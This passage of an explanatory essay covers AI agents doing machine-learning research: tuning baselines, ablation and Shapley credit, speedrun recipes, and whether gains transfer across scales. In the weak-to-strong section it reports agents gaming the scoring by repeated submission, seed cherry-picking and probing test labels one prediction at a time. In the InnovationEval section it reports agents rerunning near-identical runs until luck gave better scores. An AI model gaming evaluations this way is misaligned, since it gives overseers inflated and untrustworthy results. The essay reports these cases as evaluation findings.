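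The strongest classical methods learn from earlier trials. TPE estimates which values are more common in good trials than in bad ones and tries more of them. SMAC trains a set of decision trees to predict the score. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes the distribution toward the settings that worked. Ferreira and colleagues also built a hybrid, Centaur, in which CMA-ES proposes a setting for every trial, but a language model may replace the proposal in 30% of trials.

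All methods started from about 0.991 bits per byte. The table gives the average best score over the three searches and the share of trials that ran out of memory. Two methods appear twice because the researchers tested them with different language models.

| Method | Best bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
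| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 | 61% |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings, with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

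TPE adjusted 14 existing settings and improved the score by about 0.014. Even random search gained about 0.004. If an agent gains about 0.014 on this task, that is therefore no evidence that it found a new training idea.

In Ferreira and colleagues' data, the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 tied with TPE, although they conclude that it fell short. The difference was 0.0002, with a standard error of about 0.0019 based on the variation between searches. Centaur, using the same model, beat TPE by 0.0029, or about 2.2 standard errors, which is only suggestive with three searches per method. The researchers didn't count the time the language models took to respond, and agents have become much stronger since Opus 4.6. The comparison is therefore more useful for measuring what tuning can achieve on this task than for ranking agents against classical methods.

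Agents may do better when they have only a few training runs. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (Li, 2026), an agent using Opus 4.6 adjusted the settings for training a small language model to classify film reviews. It averaged 92.4% accuracy after about nine runs, compared with 92.2% for the tuning algorithm TPE after 20. The test had 872 reviews, so the accuracy gap is only about two reviews, but the agent needed about half as many runs.

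Most of the agent's gain came from its first proposal, which multiplied the learning rate by five and also changed the schedule and the size of the trainable part of the model. The final learning rate was at least ten times the starting one. The agent mostly applied standard knowledge to a poorly tuned recipe. That saves compute for someone without a good recipe, but the same changes would have improved a well-tuned baseline much less.

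## Removing parts to see which ones matter

A recipe can beat a well-tuned baseline even if half of its parts do nothing. The agent kept some edits only because they scored well by chance, and others may have stopped helping since. To find out which parts of the finished recipe matter, researchers use ablation, which means removing or switching off a part, training again and comparing the results.

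### Designs and their cost

Leave-one-out ablation removes one part at a time from the finished recipe, restoring each before removing the next. A part's credit is how much worse the result gets without it. For a recipe with 20 changes, like Karpathy's, running eight seeds for each removal takes 160 runs, plus eight runs of the full recipe for comparison. Adding each part to the baseline by itself takes the same number of runs, but measures what each change does without the other 19.

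A factorial design tests every combination of the changes. Three changes make eight combinations, and each change is present in four and absent from the other four, so every run helps measure every change. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run's result across seeds, eight runs measure each change's average effect with a standard error of 0.71σ. Leave-one-out with eight runs, two for each recipe, gives a standard error of σ.

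But each added change doubles the number of combinations, so 20 changes have 1,048,576. In their May 2026 experiment, Prime Intellect's agents used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours for about 10,000 runs, or about 1.4 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, the 160 leave-one-out runs would take about 220 GPU-hours, and running every combination once would take about 1.5 million.

Researchers can test fewer combinations if they assume that changes interact only in pairs. For 20 changes, they would need to estimate the baseline result, 20 individual effects and 190 pair effects, which takes at least 211 well-chosen recipes. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this assumption. On standard tuning benchmarks, individual effects and small-group interactions explained most of the improvement. Agent-built recipes may have more complicated interactions, because the agent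 selects each edit for its effect when added to all the earlier ones.

Shapley credit, which comes from game theory, divides the total gain among the changes. Suppose someone adds the changes to the baseline one by one, in some order, and records how much each improves the result when it goes in. A change's Shapley credit is its average improvement over all possible orders:

credit(i) = average over orders of [gain(S and i) − gain(S)]

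Here S is the set of changes already in place when change i is added. The credits add up to the gain of the full recipe, but calculating them exactly requires results for every subset. *HyperSHAP* defines this credit for training settings. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) proposes training a second model to predict the score from the settings and calculating the credits from its predictions. This avoids most of the training runs, but the credits are only as accurate as the predictions.

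### Two invented examples

Suppose a baseline takes 3,000 steps to reach its target, and an agent has two changes to try, A and B.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2,980 steps | 3,010 steps |
| B alone | 2,985 steps | 3,005 steps |
| A and B together | 2,980 steps | 2,970 steps |
| Total gain | 20 | 30 |
| Leave-one-out credits (A + B) | 5 + 0 = 5 | 35 + 40 = 75 |
| Credits from adding one at a time | 20 + 15 = 35 | −10 − 5 = −15 |
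| Shapley credits | 12.5 + 7.5 = 20 | 12.5 + 17.5 = 30 |

In the first example, A and B have much the same effect. Removing A loses only 5 steps of the gain because B still provides most of the same benefit, and removing B loses none. Leave-one-out therefore accounts for only 5 of the 20 steps gained. In the second example, each change does harm without the other. Removing either one loses the joint gain and leaves the harm done by the other, so the credits add up to 75 for a gain of 30.

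The interaction between two changes is the total gain from making both minus the sum of their separate gains. It is −15 in the first example and +45 in the second. With two changes, the leave-one-out credits add up to the total gain plus the interaction, and the credits from adding one at a time add up to the total gain minus the interaction. These exact rules don't hold for larger recipes, but credits that add up to far more or less than the total gain are still a sign that the parts interact.

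The order in which an agent tests changes also matters. In the first example, an agent that tries A first will keep it and reject B. An agent that tries B first will keep both and log a 15-step gain for B, although B contributes nothing to the finished recipe. In the second example, an agent that tests one change at a time will reject both and never find the 30-step gain.

Researchers also shouldn't remove all the parts with zero credit together. If B alone had reached 2,980 steps too, leave-one-out would have given both changes zero credit, but removing both would have lost the entire 20-step improvement. It is safer to remove one part and measure again before considering the next.

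Seed noise limits what any of these designs can detect. On the nanoGPT speedrun, the standard deviation of the difference between two eight-run means is equivalent to at least nine steps, so leave-one-out with eight seeds will usually miss a part that saves five. All 20 comparisons also use the same runs of the full recipe, so if those runs were lucky, every part will look more useful than it is. Researchers should therefore rerun the full recipe on new seeds before removing anything.

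### Interactions in systems that machines built

In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026), two automated searches edited the programs that language models use to navigate simulated spaces. The researchers then added each edit the searches kept to the original program by itself. For a program called MapGPT, one edit from the first search raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points, and one from the second raised it by 5.2. The full sets of edits raised it by 5.6 and 6.6 points, respectively. Each of the other edits, added alone, changed it by between −3.6 and +0.3 points.

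The first search's other edits therefore seem to have contributed nothing. The second search is harder to interpret, because its full set of edits scored higher than its best single edit even though the set included the edit that lowered the score by 3.6 points on its own. That edit may do no harm when combined with the others, but the result could also be due to chance, since there were only three passes over the test episodes.

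*Learning from Research* (2026) found that the modules that scored best individually didn't make the best combination. When the researchers replaced one module of a language-model agent with another that scored lower on its own (73.7% instead of 75.4%), the full combination's score rose from 80.7% to 84.8%. The test had only 57 tasks, which the researchers ran three times, so the replacement was worse by about one task and the combination improved by between two and three tasks.

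If removing each part barely lowers the score, that can also mean that the researchers didn't remove the part that mattered. *RSI-Opt* (2026) describes an agent that designs optimizers and, over several generations, improves its own code library, its playbook of written procedures and its prompt. The final version scored 14.33 on the training tasks, compared with 10.48 for an agent with a fixed prompt. It scored 14.45 without the library and 13.60 without the playbook. Added together, these two changes account for only about 0.6 of the 3.85 points gained. The rest might come from the evolved prompt, from changes in how the agent paced its work, which the researchers did not isolate, or from overlap between the library and the playbook.

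Changes interact more strongly when a recipe has to meet a hard limit. In the image-classification task that Ning and colleagues set, a recipe had to reach 96% accuracy in as little time as possible. One agent shortened the training run to 25.17 seconds but fell just short of 96%. A faster warmup, the phase at the start of training when the learning rate rises, then restored the accuracy, and the final recipe took 25.15 seconds. Removing the new warmup would probably drop accuracy below 96% again, so leave-one-out would give a failure instead of a number of seconds.

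### The May 2026 record, part by part

In May, one of Prime Intellect's agents was Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and the other was Codex, running GPT-5.5. They could read other people's public speedrun entries and borrowed heavily from them. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude Code produced the record of 2,930 steps with this recipe:

| Part | Setting |
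|---|---|
| Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon | Normal phase until step 2,500 |
| SOAP | For the feed-forward matrices and the value matrices in attention |
| Muon's learning rate and weight decay | 0.0375 and 0.025 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Power of 1.2, written for 3,050 steps |
| Radial damping | 0.5 outward, 1.0 inward |
| Floor on update size relative to weight size | 0.3825 |
| AdamW's averaging constants | 0.8 and 0.99 |
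| Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, two more variants of Muon | Switched off |

Anyone can copy these settings without understanding them, but several of the parts come from human researchers who published their reasoning.

Nilin (2026), in *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon*, defines Contra-Muon by changing Muon's last step. After Muon has given every direction equal strength, Contra-Muon subtracts a fraction c of the momentum matrix M, scaled by its largest singular value s₁:

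update = (1 + c) · polar(M) − c · M/s₁

A direction with singular value s then gets a strength of 1 + c(1 − s/s₁). With c = 1, the largest direction keeps a strength of 1, and a direction half as large gets 1.5. How much a direction lowers the loss is roughly its strength times its singular value. The direction half as large therefore lowers the loss about 0.25 times as much as the largest under SGD with momentum, 0.5 times as much under Muon and 0.75 times as much under Contra-Muon. Nilin aimed to make training more diverse by giving the smaller directions more influence.

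Soft-Muon does the opposite, giving small directions less strength than Muon does. Nilin set one speedrun record with Contra-Muon and another with a schedule that moved from Contra-Muon to Soft-Muon during the run. A part may therefore help at one stage of training but not at another, and an ablation that removes it from the whole run measures only its net effect.

Radial damping slows the growth of the weights. If an update would increase the overall size of a weight matrix from 10 to 10.2, an outward factor of 0.5 rescales the result to 10.1. An inward factor of 1.0 leaves decreases in size unchanged. Nilin introduced this method in the human record of 2,990 steps, and the agent's recipe builds on that record.

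Weight decay also keeps weights from growing, so the two parts may overlap like A and B in the first example. Measuring the overlap requires four versions of the recipe: one with neither part, two with one part each, and one with both. *Radial Brake*, a later note by Nilin, plots the first three for the agent's recipe, and the record used both parts. But Nilin's code differs slightly from the record's, so a precise comparison would require running all four versions in the same code.

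### What pruning gained

Prime Intellect used leave-one-out to simplify each of the agents' main recipes. The most thorough round was on the recipe that became the record, and in that round Claude Code also retuned some settings. The recipe improved by about 20 steps, because some of its parts had been hurting it. Pruning therefore contributed about a third of the final 60-step lead over the human record. All the pruning rounds together took about 5% of the runs.

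The gain of twenty steps is at most about two standard deviations of the difference between two eight-run means, so the true gain could be noticeably larger or smaller. The measured gain also combines the effects of removing parts and retuning. But even if pruning had gained nothing, the runs would have been worthwhile, because a shorter recipe that works equally well has fewer settings to retune on a new model and fewer parts to explain.

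On their own, the agents kept adding parts and rarely tried removing any. Keller Jordan, the speedrun's founder, had advised Prime Intellect early on to include pruning rounds. In an ordinary keep-or-revert search, nothing prompts the agent to retest a part it has already accepted, so the search accumulates parts that no longer help.

Codex's best recipe took 2,950 steps, only 20 more than the record, but used rather different parts. It kept Soft-Muon and NorMuon-lite, which the record recipe switched off, and had extra rules for some attention matrices. So if a successful recipe includes a part, that is weak evidence that the part is necessary.

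### Retuning after a removal

Suppose one part of a recipe only doubles the size of every update, and the agent tunes the learning rate to 0.02 with that part in place. If someone removes the part and leaves the learning rate at 0.02, the updates are half the ideal size and the loss rises, so the part appears valuable. Doubling the learning rate to 0.04 would recover the original result exactly.

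In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) tried about 600 configurations to develop a recipe for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from a fixed set of recorded data. They then replaced individual components while keeping all other settings fixed. One replacement cut performance by 93.5%, but the search had found competitive configurations that used the same replacement with different settings elsewhere. Tarasov and Katzschmann conclude that such an ablation measures how sensitive the finished recipe is to a swap, not how important the component would be after the other settings were retuned.

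Both measurements are useful. The result with fixed settings shows what happens if researchers delete a part and change nothing else, but they should retune after removing it if they want to know whether the recipe needs the part at all. *HyperSHAP* similarly distinguishes between switching settings from old values to new ones and finding the best result available when only some settings may change.

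If researchers retune after each of 20 removals, trying ten settings each time adds 200 runs. The full recipe should get a similar amount of tuning to keep the comparison fair. Researchers also need to rerun the best of the ten settings with fresh seeds before the final comparison.

Agents also make this mistake when they add parts. Prime Intellect found that agents often tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate, and rejected it too early. This happened to Shampoo and SOAP in the first round of the May experiment. SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes.

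The learning rate schedule shows how one setting can depend on another. The record run reaches its target before the learning rate has finished falling, and according to Prime Intellect this affects the best value of the schedule's power. Shortening the schedule to match the run's actual length would probably require a new power.

### Re-ablation in August

Prime Intellect reports that in the August study of 153 speedrun attempts, the stronger agents retested the existing parts after each accepted change and removed those that no longer helped. For example, Kimi K3 added a new normalization step and then deleted two mechanisms that had produced its previous record. As in the first invented example, the mechanisms had produced a real gain when K3 added them, but the new step made them redundant.

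Claude Fable 5 found cases like the second example. When single changes stopped producing gains, it tried pairs of changes that had each done harm alone and found some that helped together. Testing every pair from a list of 50 rejected changes would mean trying 1,225 recipes, so an agent needs some idea of which changes might work together. If it tried them all, it would also have to test each pair on so few seeds that many of the apparent successes would be luck.

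A removal or addition can also fail because of a bug. Grok 4.5 twice lost the benefit of normalizing the rows of the update matrices because its code scaled the result incorrectly. Prime Intellect found that weaker agents often treated crashes they had caused as evidence against the idea they were testing.

The agent also has to decide what counts as one part. In one August run, an agent wrote a function that switched off one component of its optimizer for one family of weight matrices at a time, such as the query matrices in attention. A component that looks useful overall may help only some of the matrices, and switching it off for each family separately can show which ones.

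### An analysis of 10,469 agent experiments

Researchers can analyse the experiments an agent has already run instead of running new ablations. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 10,469 experiments by two agents, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which spent 27 days building models to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Li uses analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores into differences between groups of runs and differences within them. Runs in the same group shared a backbone (the pretrained model that turns video frames into numbers) and an encoder (the network that combines those numbers over time). The groups explained 94% of the variance, and all other settings explained 6%. Li concludes that the agents were searching for architectures and not merely tuning hyperparameters.

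The 94% figure comes from 838 runs made after the last bug fix. Over the larger set of 1,299 runs with usable records, it was 79%. When Li drew ten runs from each group so that popular combinations no longer dominated, the figure fell to 50%.

The share changes so much because it depends on which experiments the agents chose to run. Suppose two backbones have average scores of 0.90 and 0.55, and other settings make individual scores vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.05. If half the runs use each backbone, the choice of backbone explains 92% of the variance. If 99% of the runs use the better one, it explains only 33%, although the difference between the two averages is the same. If the agents use the backbones equally often but try a wider range of other settings, raising that standard deviation to 0.15, the share is 58%. Wever and colleagues point out that importance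 measured through variance depends strongly on the range of settings and how often each one is used.

Agents keep returning to promising backbones and usually give them sensible learning rates. Their logs therefore contain few runs that show how much damage a bad learning rate does, and the good backbones may do better partly because the agents worked on them more.

The 94% figure also does little to explain the differences among good recipes. All of the top 100 runs used the same backbone, V-JEPA 2, while 92% of the bottom 100 used versions of DINOv3. Among the V-JEPA 2 runs, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. Most of the 94% therefore probably reflects the single choice to use a backbone trained on video.

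Li also ran 31 randomly chosen configurations on a second collision dataset, so the sample was not chosen by agents. Architecture explained 75% of the variance there, though a different backbone performed best. The backbone alone accounted for 33%, the encoder for 16% and the interaction between them for 27%. These shares are rough because there were so few runs, and the encoder's was not statistically significant, but they suggest that the best encoder may depend on the backbone.

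Bugs affected about 8,975 of Li's experiments. For much of the project, the software ignored the agents' choice of loss function and averaged over video frames even when an agent had asked for a different method. An ablation of either choice would have found no effect, because both versions ran the same code. Before trusting an ablation that shows no effect, researchers should check that the setting changes the training.

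### Locating a gain without explaining it

Suppose that when researchers remove Contra-Muon from the May recipe and retune the rest, training reliably takes 30 more steps. That would show that the recipe can't reach its record without Contra-Muon or something equivalent, but not that Nilin's explanation is correct. With c = 1, every direction except the largest gets a strength between 1 and 2, so Contra-Muon makes the whole update larger as well as changing the balance between directions. Either effect could produce the gain, and the floor on update size could change how much each one matters.

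A narrower ablation could separate them by rescaling each Contra-Muon update to the overall size Muon's would have had, so that only the balance between directions differs. If the 30-step difference remained, the balance would be responsible. But the experiment wouldn't show why a different balance speeds up training, or whether the reason is the diversity Nilin had in mind.

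## Tests at other scales and on other data

Ablation can show which parts of a recipe matter on the model where the agent found them. Most people who want the recipe will train a different model, usually a larger one and often on other data, so a gain can pass every check on the small model and still disappear on theirs.

### Why searches use small models

The compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Researchers usually raise both together, so a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute to train. Prime Intellect's search in May took about 14,000 GPU-hours, and would have taken about 1.4 million with a model ten times as large. Researchers therefore run searches on a small model and hope that the ranking of recipes will hold on a large one.

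Whether it persists depends on how each recipe's loss falls as compute grows. A common approximation is:

L(C) = E + a · C^(−α)

Here C is compute, measured in multiples of the small run, and E is a floor that no amount of compute removes. If two recipes have the same E and α, they keep their order at every size, and the better one always saves the same share of compute. If their exponents differ, the curves cross at some size. For example, if an old recipe has a = 2.0 and α = 0.10, and a new one has a = 1.9 and α = 0.09, the new recipe starts 0.1 ahead, but the old one catches up at about 169 times the small run's compute.

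Which recipe is better can also change with model size for reasons that a smooth curve doesn't capture. A setting may fix a problem that only the small model has, or the best learning rate may shift with model size and leave one recipe badly tuned.

Even a good recipe's gain normally shrinks somewhat on a larger model. If gains on the small and large models are about equally spread across candidates and have correlation r, then the best candidate on the small model keeps, on average, a fraction r of its lead over the average candidate when tested on the large model. This is another case of the winner's curse, but running more seeds doesn't reduce it, because the part of the gain that is specific to the small model recurs on every seed.

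*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 140 tasks in which agents design machine-learning methods. Each reduced setting has to reproduce the published ranking of existing methods, a sensible check that rules out badly misleading settings. But unlike the people who designed the existing methods, an agent is optimizing for the reduced setting, so that setting could rank the existing methods correctly and still overrate the agent's.

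### Choices that changed sign

At University College Dublin, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an unusual image classifier over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent changed one thing at a time in about 100 experiments. It began on CIFAR-10 and ended up with a model of 5.8 million weights. It then moved to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and a model of 22 million weights. Three of its earlier findings reversed:

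| Choice | Effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy | Effect on CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Using mixup | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Using label smoothing | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Removing drop-path | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

Mixup trains the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. Label smoothing trains it to be slightly less than fully confident in the right class. Drop-path skips random parts of the network during training. All three make it harder for a model to memorize its training images. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class, and the second model was nearly four times as large, so memorization was probably a greater risk there.

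That explanation fits all three reversals, but the dataset and the model size changed together, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute the first two reversals to the number and similarity of the classes, and the third to the model's capacity. The evidence is weaker for label smoothing than for mixup. On CIFAR-10, the effect of label smoothing amounts to 13 images out of 10,000, and the agent never ran the multi-seed tests its instructions suggested. The effects of mixup are larger and harder to attribute to luck.

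The agent carried its old settings over to the new dataset and retested them only after a human told it to retune. Safdar and Saadeldin recommend recording the model size and dataset with every accepted change, and retesting the most important ones whenever the model size or dataset changes.

Some findings did carry over. On both datasets, deeper networks beat wider ones with the same number of weights. The agent's CIFAR-100 design also reached 79.0% on ImageNet when fully trained, which Safdar and Saadeldin describe as usable but short of the best. Further search on ImageNet was much less productive, with 18 experiments producing two improvements that added 0.26 points in total.

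### Ranking data recipes at two sizes

A team can test a small model as a stand-in by taking several recipes, good and bad, and comparing their order at two sizes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, did this with recipes for choosing training data. Each recipe filters a pool of 90,000 example instructions and answers through an ordered series of steps, such as removing near-duplicates. The search ran on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. Wu and colleagues then used seven of the resulting datasets to train the version with 7 billion. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

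| Recipe | Score at 1.5B | Rank | Score at 7B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 2 | 51.92 | 1 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 1 | 51.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 4 | 51.76 | 3 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 5 | 50.33 | 4 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 3 | 49.22 | 5 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 7 | 44.54 | 6 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 6 | 39.47 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement. With d for the difference between a recipe's two ranks and n for the number of recipes, it is:

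ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/336 = 0.82, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Much of that agreement comes from recipes 6 and 7, which did badly at both sizes. When the other five are ranked on their own, the correlation falls to 0.6. Two unrelated rankings of five recipes would agree at least that well about one time in six. The small model identified the bad recipes well, but there is only weak evidence that it could rank the decent ones. Recipe 5 beat recipe 3 by 2.8 points on the small model and lost to it by 2.5 on the large one. This reversal is probably real, because when Wu and colleagues reran one recipe and four variants of it with new random seeds, the standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.6 points.

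Still, at 7 billion weights, the recipe that had won at 1.5 billion scored only 0.02 points below the best one. Wu and colleagues did not include training on the whole pool in this comparison, so it tests whether the ranking persists but not whether any of the recipes still beats using all the data.

### From the speedrun to Kimi K2

Muon is the best-known small-model discovery that spread to very large models. It entered the nanoGPT speedrun as the third record on the timed track, and the developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 later trained those models with it. A method developed on a model with 124 million weights can therefore be useful on models hundreds of times larger.

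But Muon is only one of 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, about a 31-fold speedup. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries made training about 6.7 times faster, adaptations of earlier work another 3.0 times, and new inventions another 1.6 times. These factors multiply, and the boundaries between the groups are a matter of judgement. Of the first 20 records, only Muon was an invention. An AI agent shares credit with a human for four later records, which all imported or adapted known ideas, such as faster GPU code and a higher minimum learning rate.

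Where a change came from gives some evidence, before anyone runs a test, about whether it will transfer. An imported technique has usually worked somewhere else already, while an invention, or a constant that an agent tuned to four digits on one model, has no such history. Muon's success shows that an invention can transfer, but to estimate how often this happens, we would need to know how many records large labs tried and dropped.

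Every entry in the contest trains a model of the same size, so the results also can't show whether a change's benefit grows or shrinks with scale. Muon's benefit can appear to do either, depending on how researchers adjust its settings for larger models.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong researchers

A person designed Muon, but Anthropic has tested methods designed by agents, first on new tasks and then on a production model. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (not the team that benchmarked eleven optimizers) gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The goal is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

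The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on the true labels. If the teacher got 60% right and the ceiling was 80%, a student that got 75% right would score 0.75.

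Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, loosely described research direction and could read the others' findings and code. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress.

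The 0.97 probably overstates the gain on fresh data, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect turned the test set into validation data. Agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. They also worked out the true labels of a few test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

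The researchers then tested two of the best methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. Neither task had been used to find the methods, and the researchers allowed retuning but no other changes. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human-tuned result on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

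The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The method produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 in the search.

That method uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the student's estimate. Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the student gives A only a 20% chance of being the better reply, the combined probability is 37%, and the method reverses the label. If the student gives A a 48% chance, the combined probability is 68%, and the label stands. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak for the method to correct many labels.

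Because the researchers knew how the method worked, they could identify what was missing. They suspect that asking the model for its opinion as a one-token choice between A and B was too simple, and that letting it reason first might help. One trial of one method provides little evidence of how often agents' ideas would work in production.

New data is also a weak test if it contains the same shortcut as the old data. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. According to Wen and colleagues, methods that exploited patterns like this also did well on the test problems from a different source. Tests on small models can also miss good ideas. Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed in this study, but they might work with more capable models.

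A later Anthropic Fellows project guarded against overfitting by giving agents several benchmarks. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs). The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

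For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. The first two results are good evidence that the methods transfer, though beating an untreated model is easier than beating a well-tuned alternative.

### Longer training and hidden settings

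A recipe can also fail to transfer to a longer run of the same model. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted Karpathy's autoresearch code to nine goals, such as reaching a fixed quality with the fewest tokens or in the least time. Each candidate trained for up to ten minutes. They then trained six winning programs from scratch for an hour, without further search.

After 30 minutes, the six programs had used 28% to 43% less of the resource they were selected to save than the starting program needed to reach the same quality. Four of them stayed ahead of the starting program for 42 to 51 minutes. By 60 minutes, all six were behind it. The starting program finished at 0.9295 bits per byte, and the other six finished between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

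The learning-rate schedules explain at least part of the reversal. In one program, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model could learn almost nothing from then on. In another, it fell to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes. Stretching each schedule to cover the full hour would show how much of the reversal came from the schedule.

The ideas did better than the finished programs. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries, which it could choose from, change and combine, and let it search again with one-hour runs. The resulting model reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program at the same size. Some of that gain may come from the new search, which tuned the recipe for an hour of training. A similar search without the library would show how much the earlier discoveries contributed.

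MLS-Bench tests each method in at least three settings, one of which differs markedly from the rest. For most of the AI models that Lyu and colleagues tested, especially the strong ones, the gap between that setting and the others narrowed as the models revised their methods. Their improvements therefore weren't just tuned to the familiar settings.

More intensive search gave the opposite result. The researchers tried an evolutionary search and a system that keeps training the agent on its own experimental results, and gave both access to only two of three settings. Scores held steady or rose on those two settings but fell on the third, hidden one. Agents in the main experiments had little opportunity to overfit because they could run only three tests per task.

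Lyu and colleagues also let agents decide how to divide their compute among models of 51 million to 345 million weights before submitting a method for a full-size test. Of five agents, only the one running on GPT-5.4 did better this way than with a fixed plan of full-size runs, and the others generally did worse. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer ones may choose their small experiments better.

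InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI, is stricter about what counts as a discovery. The agents had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both agents repeated nearly identical runs until luck produced better scores. These results come from the task the agents worked on, so they help show whether the gains were real but not whether they transfer.

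### Is autoresearch mostly overfitting?

In October 2026 the researcher Jayden Teoh argued that autoresearch is mostly overfitting to one setting. This differs from overfitting to a validation sample, because a schedule may be the best one for a ten-minute run on any sample of text and still be wrong for an hour-long run. That schedule works for someone who only wants the ten-minute model, but the criticism matters to people who want to use the recipe in other settings.

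Several of the failures fit the criticism. Drop-path, mixup and the Arena schedules all used settings tuned to one dataset, model size or training length. The weak-to-strong method that failed in production depended on a signal that wasn't available there in usable form.

But some agent-made changes have worked in new settings. The 20 changes from Karpathy's agent cut training time on a model twice as deep, and Anthropic's agents found methods that carried over to mathematics and to larger models. Muon doesn't count against Teoh's argument, because an agent didn't find it. The agents' successes may not be typical, since people are more likely to test and publicize the most promising results.

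The criticism is probably right about finely tuned numbers but too strong about methods. It is still unclear whether "mostly" is fair, because the tests so far have largely measured complete recipes or hand-picked ideas. A better test would measure the gain from every change a search accepted, and from a random sample of those it rejected, at both the original size and a larger one. A correlation near zero between the gains at the two sizes would support Teoh. With 20 accepted changes, 20 rejected ones and eight seeds each, the test would need 320 runs at each size, plus the baseline runs.

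### Several sizes instead of one larger run

A single test on a larger model shows whether a gain survives at that size, but gives little indication of what happens beyond it. For the two invented recipes with exponents of 0.10 and 0.09, the results would be:

| Compute, relative to the small run | Old recipe's loss above the floor | New recipe's loss above the floor | Compute the old recipe needs to match the new one |
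|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 1.67 times as much |
| 10 | 1.589 | 1.544 | 1.33 times as much |
| 100 | 1.262 | 1.255 | 1.05 times as much |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.020 | 0.84 times as much |

A team that tested only at 10 times the compute would find the new recipe clearly ahead and might adopt it for a run at 1,000 times, where it would do worse. A team that tested at 1, 10 and 100 times would see the advantage shrink from 1.67 to 1.33 to 1.05. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 0.79, so the second team could correctly predict 0.84 at 1,000 times.

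The gap in loss is a less reliable guide than the saving in compute. If both exponents had been 0.10, the gap would still have shrunk from 0.100 to 0.063 at 100 times the compute, even though the old recipe would have needed 1.67 times as much compute to match the new one at every size.

The two large optimizer benchmarks found similar speedups for Muon at around 500 million weights. Their disagreement about whether the speedup lasts appeared only in their results at larger sizes.

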